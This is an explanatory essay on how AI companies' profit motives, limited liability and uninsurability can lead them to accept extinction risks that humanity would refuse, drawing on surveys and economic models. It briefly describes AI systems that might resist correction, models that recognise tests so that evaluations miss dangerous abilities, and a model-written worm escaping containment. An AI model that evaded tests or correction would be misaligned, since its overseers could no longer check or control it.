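# How the profit motives of companies can diverge from humanity's interest in survival

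## Companies, profit and risks to the whole species

Private companies develop several technologies that could, in the worst case, kill every human being or leave humanity permanently unable to govern its own future. Managers and investors seeking a return on their money decide how fast to build, how much to spend on precautions and when to sell. Economists and lawyers have long studied how the search for profit can lead a business to harm other people, mostly through polluted rivers, dangerous products and failed banks, but they were late to consider the survival of the species. Nuclear weapons, the obvious threat to human survival during the Cold War, belonged to governments, while advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belongs mainly to companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, reports that almost all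 the foreign policy experts surveyed agreed that AI laboratories are already gaining power relative to the public sector.

No company profits from extinction, since its customers, staff and owners would die with everyone else. But a company might accept a danger that humanity as a whole would refuse, for several reasons. Perhaps its owners stand to gain far more than they stand to lose, or no court would survive to punish them. A cautious company may lose its market to hastier competitors. People who know of a danger may hide it from those who could stop them, and companies may influence or strike bargains with the officials who write their rules.

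### Species-level risk

A species-level risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. Most disasters fall outside this definition. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions worldwide, but in both cases the survivors rebuilt and could learn from what had happened. The chance to learn matters a great deal for companies, because the usual ways of disciplining a business, such as lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, take effect after the harm.

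The boundary is not sharp, because nobody knows whether humanity could recover from a disaster that killed nine people in ten. Loss of control is even harder to define, since it includes futures in which people survive but no longer have any say in what happens to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that when experts give a probability of "doom" from AI, some mean extinction, some mean permanent disempowerment and some mean any existential catastrophe, so their figures do not always measure the same thing. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) cautions that a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and that proof that a technology could contribute to a cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction.

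Natural causes seem to contribute little to the risk of human extinction. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for the chance that an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods will happen in the next. *Homo sapiens* has survived roughly 3,000 centuries, so the estimated chance of extinction in the next one is about 0.03%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a looser bound of around 1%, and concludes that if humanity did die out within a century, human activity would almost certainly have caused it. The paper names bioterrorism, climate change, nuclear winter and AI as possible ways this could happen.

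### What a company is, and what its directors owe

A company, or corporation in American usage, is a legal person separate from its owners. It can hold property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Shareholders supply money in exchange for shares. They elect directors, who set the company's strategy and appoint executives to run it day to day.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a company with assets of $200 million, and the company causes $1 billion of damage. The company must pay out everything it has. The investor loses the $10,000 but keeps all other personal property, and the victims go without the remaining $800 million. Courts rarely set this protection aside, though they may do so where, for example, the owners used the company as a sham. Limited liability is useful because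 it lets people invest in a business without having to watch over it, but it also places part of the cost of a very large accident on strangers.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its shareholders. Many people believe that in the United States this duty requires them to maximise profit, a belief usually traced to the Michigan Supreme Court's 1919 decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and spoke of sharing the company's success with workers and car buyers. The judges held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But they refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories, saying that judges are not business experts.

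Courts now generally defer to directors' business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, had adequate information and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who argues only that another course would have earned more will therefore lose. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president would not install floodlights for profitable night games, reportedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court left the decision to the directors.

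So directors may delay a product, pay for safety research, give to charity or turn away a lucrative customer, provided they can connect the choice to the company's interest over some reasonable period. They may not enrich themselves at the company's expense, decide without informing themselves, or knowingly break the law because breaking it pays. In Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, two further limits apply. Once directors decide to sell control of the company for cash, they must seek the best price. And they may not openly treat the shareholders' financial interest as irrelevant: in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted against a minority shareholder, because they defended the site's community culture for its own sake and showed no link to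 the value of the shares. (A public benefit corporation, a variant that some AI companies have chosen, gives directors more room.)

Very little in American company law would force directors to release a product that might kill everyone. They could easily justify postponing it by arguing that the company would be worth nothing if all its customers died. The pressure to release it comes from other sources, such as investors who can replace the board, executives whose pay depends on the share price, the need to raise more money, and competitors.

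### Costs that fall on other people

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, suppose a dye factory beside a river would have to spend $1 million a year to treat its waste. If it dumps the waste untreated, people downstream lose $3 million a year in dead fish and dirty drinking water. Dumping then has a private cost (the cost to the factory itself) of zero and a social cost (the cost to everyone together) of $3 million. A manager who looks only at the accounts will dump the waste, even without any malice, saving the factory $1 million and leaving the community as a whole, including the factory, $2 million worse off.

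A tax on the waste, a successful lawsuit or a ban could each change the manager's calculation. A personal stake could too, but perhaps not by enough. If the factory's owners live downstream and suffer 1% of the damage themselves, they lose $30,000 a year and still save $1 million. Extinction is similar in that the people who run a dangerous company are exposed to the harm along with everyone else, but their own share of it may be small compared with what they expect to gain.

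Externalities can also be positive. A firm that invents a vaccine collects only part of the vaccine's value to the world, so it may invest too little in it. Companies make the same argument about AI, and it has some force, because if AI cured diseases, delaying it would also harm people. Judging whether a company is moving too fast therefore requires comparing the harms and benefits that it leaves out of its accounts. In the case of extinction, the harms include the loss of all later generations, who cannot influence the company by buying its product or suing it.

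### Which private technologies could carry such a risk

The space industry is the weakest example. Colliding satellites could fill useful orbits with debris and do great economic damage, but people on the ground would survive. More exotic possibilities, such as contamination from samples brought back from other planets or the deliberate redirection of an asteroid, could in principle threaten everyone, but they depend on unlikely biology or on abilities that no company yet has.

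Biotechnology is more worrying. Diseases already spread by themselves, and laboratories can alter them. Private firms synthesise DNA to order, and AI companies now sell systems that can explain laboratory work to amateurs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is good evidence of a danger of mass death but weaker evidence of a danger of extinction, because to cause extinction a pathogen would have to reach isolated populations, kill almost everyone it infected and spread despite every countermeasure. In late 2024 a group of scientists described in *Science* one candidate that might come closer, "mirror" bacteria. Nobody has made these bacteria, which would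 be built from mirror-image versions of normal molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Among the risks that companies pose to the whole species, advanced AI has drawn the most expert concern. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to check which aims the training has produced. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described a real risk that development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Bengio and Clare's team report that models now distinguish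 tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

### How large is the risk from AI?

AI researchers generally take the risk to humanity seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or severely and permanently reduce its power over its own future, and 72% of all respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

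Grace's survey is the fourth in a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, which runs the series, explains the method of the very similar 2023 round in its *FAQ*. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied. One concern is that alarmed researchers are more likely to reply, so the organisers mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid people to take part. They also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and found a median of 5%, the same as for the whole group. This largely answers the concern, though it cannot show what the 85% who did not reply believed.

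*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full account of the 2023 round, reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. One version asked about AI advances in general, one about the next hundred years, and one about human inability to control advanced systems. The mean answer for the next hundred years was 14.4%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

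Individual experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, at under 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It puts LeCun's fellow laureates Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Among people who run AI companies, it lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 to 25% and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, at 10 to 30%.

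There are good reasons to doubt such numbers. There is no record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Davila Montenegro points out that a forecast of extinction by a given date assumes that dangerous abilities appear, someone deploys them, they defeat the safeguards and they then eliminate humanity, and each of these steps needs its own argument. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions. They also argued that speculation about the far future draws attention away from the discrimination, lost privacy and weakened labour rights that AI already causes.

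In a separate University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and only 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked an open question about what worried respondents most about AI, and in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* its members describe the answers as "a very different story" from the one about existential threat. These results can be reconciled with the other survey's, even though they seem to support the sceptics. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm, worry most about misinformation, and still think there is one chance in ten of catastrophe. AI Impacts, a rival pollster, adds that only 4% of those the London team approached took part.

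Another objection is that AI companies may talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would shut out smaller competitors. If so, the profit motive would inflate estimates of the risk. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't settle whether they now find it useful.

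Both surveys date from 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. More recent statements tend to express alarm. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans at about 50%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In a survey reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

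None of this supports an estimate of the probability of disaster, even to the nearest ten percentage points. If LeCun is right, there is almost no risk of this kind for AI companies to mishandle. If the typical survey answer of 5% is roughly right, much depends on the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which a gamble stops being worth taking for a given party. This threshold can differ between a company and humanity.

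## Why the same gamble can pay for a company and not for humanity

A company that builds a dangerous technology gains *B* if it goes well and loses *L* if it ends in disaster, which has probability *p*. The gamble is worthwhile on average if the expected gain, (1 − *p*)*B*, is larger than the expected loss, *pL*. This is true whenever *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), the break-even risk. Humanity faces the same *p*, but its *B* and *L* are different, so its break-even risk usually is too.

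### An illustration

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can add $100 billion to its value by releasing a new AI system, but if the system goes wrong, everyone dies and the company is worth nothing. The release raises the company's expected value as long as the risk of that outcome is below 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

The release would also bring humanity $10 trillion, a hundred times what the company gets. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, and at $1 million per life their deaths would be a loss of $8,200 trillion. Humanity's break-even risk is 10/(10 + 8,200), or about 0.12%. If the true risk is 1%, then on average the company gains $89 billion and humanity loses about $72 trillion.

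The company receives 1% of the benefit and bears about 0.012% of the loss, since it cannot lose more than it is worth. A company accepts more risk than humanity would whenever its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss, which is likely but not guaranteed. If humanity's gain were $1,000 trillion and the company's gain were unchanged, humanity's limit would be 1,000/(1,000 + 8,200), about 11%, while the company's would stay at 9%. That gain equals eight or nine years of world output, which is not absurd for a technology that permanently sped up growth or ended most disease. At a risk of 10%, the company would turn down a gamble that humanity ought to take, because it would collect only one ten-thousandth of the benefit. Much of the good and harm that companies do falls on others, so a company may accept either more or less risk than humanity should.

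The case against the companies therefore depends partly on the size of AI's benefits and the value of a life. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. If that figure applied to everyone on Earth, humanity's limit would fall from 11% to 1.2%, even with the $1,000 trillion gain.

The formula also treats the gamble as a single event, while AI companies release new models every few months. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson gave his own as 2%. If companies applied that limit to each release separately, and each carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half after 35 releases.

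### What economists find

Adding up dollars ignores that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If AI made everyone ten times richer, their lives would probably not become ten times better. The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes this effect in a model of the choice between growth and extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a leading economics journal published in 2024. The model uses a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

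In the simplest version, society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a hazard of 1% a year, the rate at which a disaster occurs if it has not occurred yet. Jones says the 1% is made up. Americans appear to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk from running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so they should run it. As they grow richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

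With logarithmic utility, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance that humanity has died out is about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility, because the expected loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is only 10%.

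Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk that society should accept for an AI that raises growth from 2% a year to 10%, or that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. In some cases the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
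|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% because it can add little to well-being. Under Jones's assumptions, with a coefficient of 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth adds 1 and extinction takes away 6, so the break-even risk is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. The model sets no such ceiling on the gains from longer lives, so a cure for ageing or cancer justifies far more risk than any amount of money.

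Most estimates of how people behave put the coefficient of risk aversion above 1, and Jones finds the logarithmic results for infinite wealth unappealing. At a coefficient of 2, the median AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk, 5%, is almost exactly the highest risk worth taking in the model for fast growth alone. It is well below the limit if AI also halves the death rate. Much of the disagreement about whether to go ahead could therefore be about how much AI will improve medicine. Jones mentions one reason for more caution, which is that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think it is worse.

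Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more extreme numbers. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a world in which AI takes over economic decisions and growth reaches 30%. With a coefficient of 2 and a 3% discount rate, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of only about one in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is about 45%.

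The very low figure warrants caution. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero for a person at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With a coefficient of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, so hardly any benefit could justify putting it at risk. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, Growiec and Prettner's equations give a limit of about 8%. That is close to Jones's answer, so the two models differ less in how they treat extinction than in how much they assume people value being alive.

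They also find that, even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is more plausible than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30% a year, people would return to their old standard of living within about seven years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and considers only how much to spend on safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years and half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output on safety every year for the decade, which lowers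 the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up almost 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The average justified spending was 8.1% of output, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. But in a third of them the right amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. So the argument for a large safety budget needs some evidence that safety research works.

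A company has much less reason than humanity to pay to reduce the risk. Cutting it from 1% to 0.67% is worth less than $4 billion to the trillion-dollar company in the illustration, but about $27 trillion to humanity, with the $10 trillion gain. Jones writes of "huge externalities" from AI companies' actions and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### Distant losses and future generations

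Economists usually discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Investors in risky companies tend to demand a higher return, and at 10% a year a dollar due in thirty years is worth about six cents now. So a danger that takes decades to develop makes almost no difference to what the company is worth today, while the next few years' profits count nearly in full.

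Public decisions can go wrong in the same way. Assuming logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner calculate when a planner would choose 30% growth followed by *certain* extinction over ordinary growth with no extinction. The planner accepts if extinction is at least 30 years away at a discount rate of 5%, 85 years at 1%, or about 267 years at 0.2%. With no discounting, the planner never accepts, because an endless future is worth more than any finite one.

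When the risk is immediate, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite wealth and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and eventually to zero as the weight increases further. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum well-being that wealth can provide, so getting there sooner gains them little, while extinction loses everything. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

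These results depend on whose lives count. Häggström cites an estimate that 10 million billion people could still be born on Earth. Counting each of them at $1 million would lower humanity's limit in the illustration from 11% to about one in ten million. That comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the gain to those people if AI improves their lives too, which it might. Many people also doubt that anyone can be wronged by never being born.

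People can worry about extinction without settling that question. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do today. Jones's main estimate of 15.8% also leaves out future people. Including just one future population the size of today's raises it to 29.5%.

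Leaving future people out of the calculation can also make the gamble look far better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that AI far beyond human ability could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. They stand to gain 1,360 years and lose 40, so launching such an AI raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

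The figure of 97% holds only if AI nearly abolishes ageing in time to help people alive today. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three. The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but companies and governments could launch later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save more of today's people than it would lose, because 1% of humanity is 82 million people. Bostrom's more detailed models include the option of waiting, and under many assumptions the best choice in them is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full use.

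### If everyone dies, the executives die too

The people who run and own a dangerous AI company would die with everyone else. This might suggest that the harm isn't really an externality, and that a company taking too much risk must be making a mistake. *Making Sense of the Death Race* addresses this as a question many readers will have. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

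The objection is stronger than it first appears, because people who run large AI companies tend to be rich already. Suppose an executive consumes a hundred times as much as the average American. On Jones's scale, with a coefficient of 2, this person's well-being is 6.99 out of a maximum of 7, so no amount of extra money would justify accepting more than about a 0.14% chance of dying. So if executives wanted only to consume more, the richest of them should be the most careful.

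Like factory owners who live downstream of their own waste, executives bear only a small part of the loss, which is their own lives plus whatever value they place on everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. If calling it off would lose them a tenth of what their career is worth to them, they will go ahead unless they value humanity's future at more than ten times their career, which many decent people might not.

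The personal gain can also be very large, and much of it is not money. The head of the company that builds the first superhuman AI might expect fame, a place in history and enormous power. An engineer who is not yet rich may be motivated by a salary in the millions. Häggström adds that several AI companies began with founders who distrusted their rivals and thought it important for humanity that their own company build it first. Such a founder may sincerely believe that going faster serves the public.

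Another possible gain is a longer life. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the risk from launching a powerful AI falls as safety research continues, but waiting exposes people to other threats. If the launch risk falls by a fraction *r* each year and the annual hazard from other threats is *h*, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *r* is 10% and other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. But a person with a 1% chance of dying each year, who cares only about living to see the benefits, would launch at about 9%. Executives' mortality can therefore make them less patient than humanity should be, but the same is true of everyone else alive today, so the problem would exist even without companies.

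A company has even less to lose by building the technology if it believes others will build it anyway. Suppose the trillion-dollar company thinks there is a 19% chance that its rivals will destroy the world without it, and a 20% chance if it joins them. If it alone controlled the technology, it would refuse a 20% risk, which is more than twice its limit. But joining adds only one percentage point of risk, an average loss of $10 billion, and gives it an 80% chance of earning $100 billion. It therefore joins, and every other company that reasons the same way might too. Elon Musk explained his own decision in similar terms in 2025, saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that, even if the outcome were bad, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes these remarks but doubts that such reasoning is the main motive at most AI companies.

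Executives may also disagree with their critics about *p*. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can go ahead with a clear conscience, expecting huge benefits for everyone. The people who start AI companies are unlikely to be a fair sample of opinion, since those who expect disaster mostly choose other work. So even if people's estimates of the risk were right on average, the people making the decisions would tend to be too optimistic.

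Optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because some leaders have given high estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts it at 10 to 25%, but has stressed the 75 to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". The supplement contrasts this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Its guess is that many people in AI have got used to talking about such odds without picturing what they mean. Growiec and Prettner suggest another possibility, that people who have succeeded in business are probably less averse to risk than average. A founder and an ordinary citizen could then disagree about whether to take the gamble even if they agreed on the probability and the size of the prize.

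The best remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If executives know the risk and accept it because most of the loss falls on others, a tax, a liability rule or a ban could change their behaviour. If they underestimate the risk, better evidence might do more, and a tax set by officials who make the same mistake would be too low. The two problems also reinforce each other, because someone who stands to gain a lot and bears little of the loss has little reason to look hard for evidence against going ahead.

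### Consent

Even if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, people could object that nobody had asked them. Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström contrasts this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide on the release of GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, it might put at risk.

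Cost-benefit analysis often approves projects that leave some people worse off, and one defence is that the winners could compensate the losers. A company that builds a dam, for example, can pay to rehouse the villagers. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. An AI company's shareholders, employees and customers can accept a risk to themselves, but they cannot accept it for everyone else, such as a farmer in another country who has never heard of the company.

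Requiring permission from every individual would not work, because one stubborn person could block any large project, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would then halt. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but no existing institution could collect it. The leading Western companies answer mainly to American law, and Americans are about 4% of humanity.

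The argument also applies to governments. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a 1946 report on the question still called for further work. The American government went ahead with the test without asking the public. An institution can therefore commit this kind of wrong without a profit motive, though that motive may give companies a reason not to ask.

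Bostrom compares the launch of superhuman AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. But surgeons need the patient's permission even when the odds are good. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000, though this is his guess, not a survey result.

Delay also exposes people to a risk of death they did not choose. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do. If a healthy majority voted to wait twenty years, many of the dying would lose their only chance of a cure. No procedure can satisfy both groups, but a democratic vote would at least give both a say, whereas a company's board answers to its shareholders.

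## Why lawsuits and insurance fail to price an extinction risk

A company can usually endanger strangers without their permission, but it may have to pay them if it hurts them. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can turn harm to others into a cost to the company. If the dye factory had to pay for the damage it does downstream, its manager would find it cheaper to treat the waste, and no official would have to inspect the factory or understand how dye is made.

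American courts mostly apply a negligence standard, under which a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this standard already covers frontier AI companies. In its example, researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could plausibly win in court. Under the alternative, strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add new ones.

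### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem", the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this changes a company's behaviour. If an accident has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, society's expected loss is *pH*. A company with wealth *W* can pay at most *W*, so it expects to pay only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. Once the harm exceeds the company's wealth, making the accident worse does not increase the amount the company expects to pay.

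Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on precautions that would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. (*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.) The precautions would lower society's expected loss from $100 billion to $50 billion, so they are worth buying. But because the company can pay at most $1 trillion, they would lower its expected damages only from $10 billion to $5 billion. It would spend $20 billion to save $5 billion, so it declines. The precautions would pay for themselves only if the company could pay at least $4 trillion in damages.

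Even $1 trillion is generous, because a company's market value consists largely of expected future profits, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at about $131 billion. That would barely cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion, and would cover less than 1% of the American cost of Covid-19. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

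Shavell found that negligence law works somewhat better than strict liability. A company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so in the example the precautions would remove the whole expected payment of $10 billion, rather than half of it as under strict liability. That is still too little to justify spending $20 billion. But if the precautions cost $8 billion, the company would buy them under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on a court being able to determine afterwards what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

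A company that caused human extinction would pay no damages, however wealthy it was, because no court or claimant would remain. Its owners would lose their lives and their shares, but tort law would add nothing to that loss. Suing earlier would rarely help, since courts generally award damages for injuries, not for exposure to a danger that did no harm.

### Why insurers do not fill the gap

Insurance could in theory solve the problem, because a company pays for it before the accident. Full cover for the $10 trillion disaster would cost about $100 billion at a risk of 1% and $50 billion at 0.5%, ignoring the insurer's expenses. A fully insured company would therefore save $50 billion by taking the precautions, the same amount society saves. But the company has no reason to buy full cover, because only the first $1 trillion, which costs $10 billion, protects its own wealth. The other $9 trillion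 would cost $90 billion and protect only the victims.

No one could sell this insurance either. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Even if they put $700 billion behind a single AI company, on top of the company's own $1 trillion, the precautions would save the company and its insurers a combined $8.5 billion, less than half of what the precautions cost.

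Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over one it left out. But insurers are acting as if they agree with Anthropic's warning. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly secured at most $300 million, though Semafor describes that figure as disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a copyright dispute over books, which the company settled with authors for $1.5 billion, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could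 be too big*.

An insurer makes money by pooling many separate risks whose frequency it knows. A company that insures 100,000 houses can predict quite well how many will burn down next year, and a fire in Ohio does not spread to houses in Texas. AI has no long record of losses, and insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or how. One fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS applies a standard nine-criterion test of insurability and finds that generative AI fails three criteria outright: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the information available to the insurer.

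Better data would help insurers price the risk of ordinary accidents, but not of extinction. Extinction would kill the insurers too, so they would never have to pay claims for it and have no financial reason to charge for the risk. Even with perfect information and unlimited capital, an insurer would charge an AI company nothing for the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, though it would charge a great deal for the chance of one that kills a billion people.

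### What capped liability did in nuclear power

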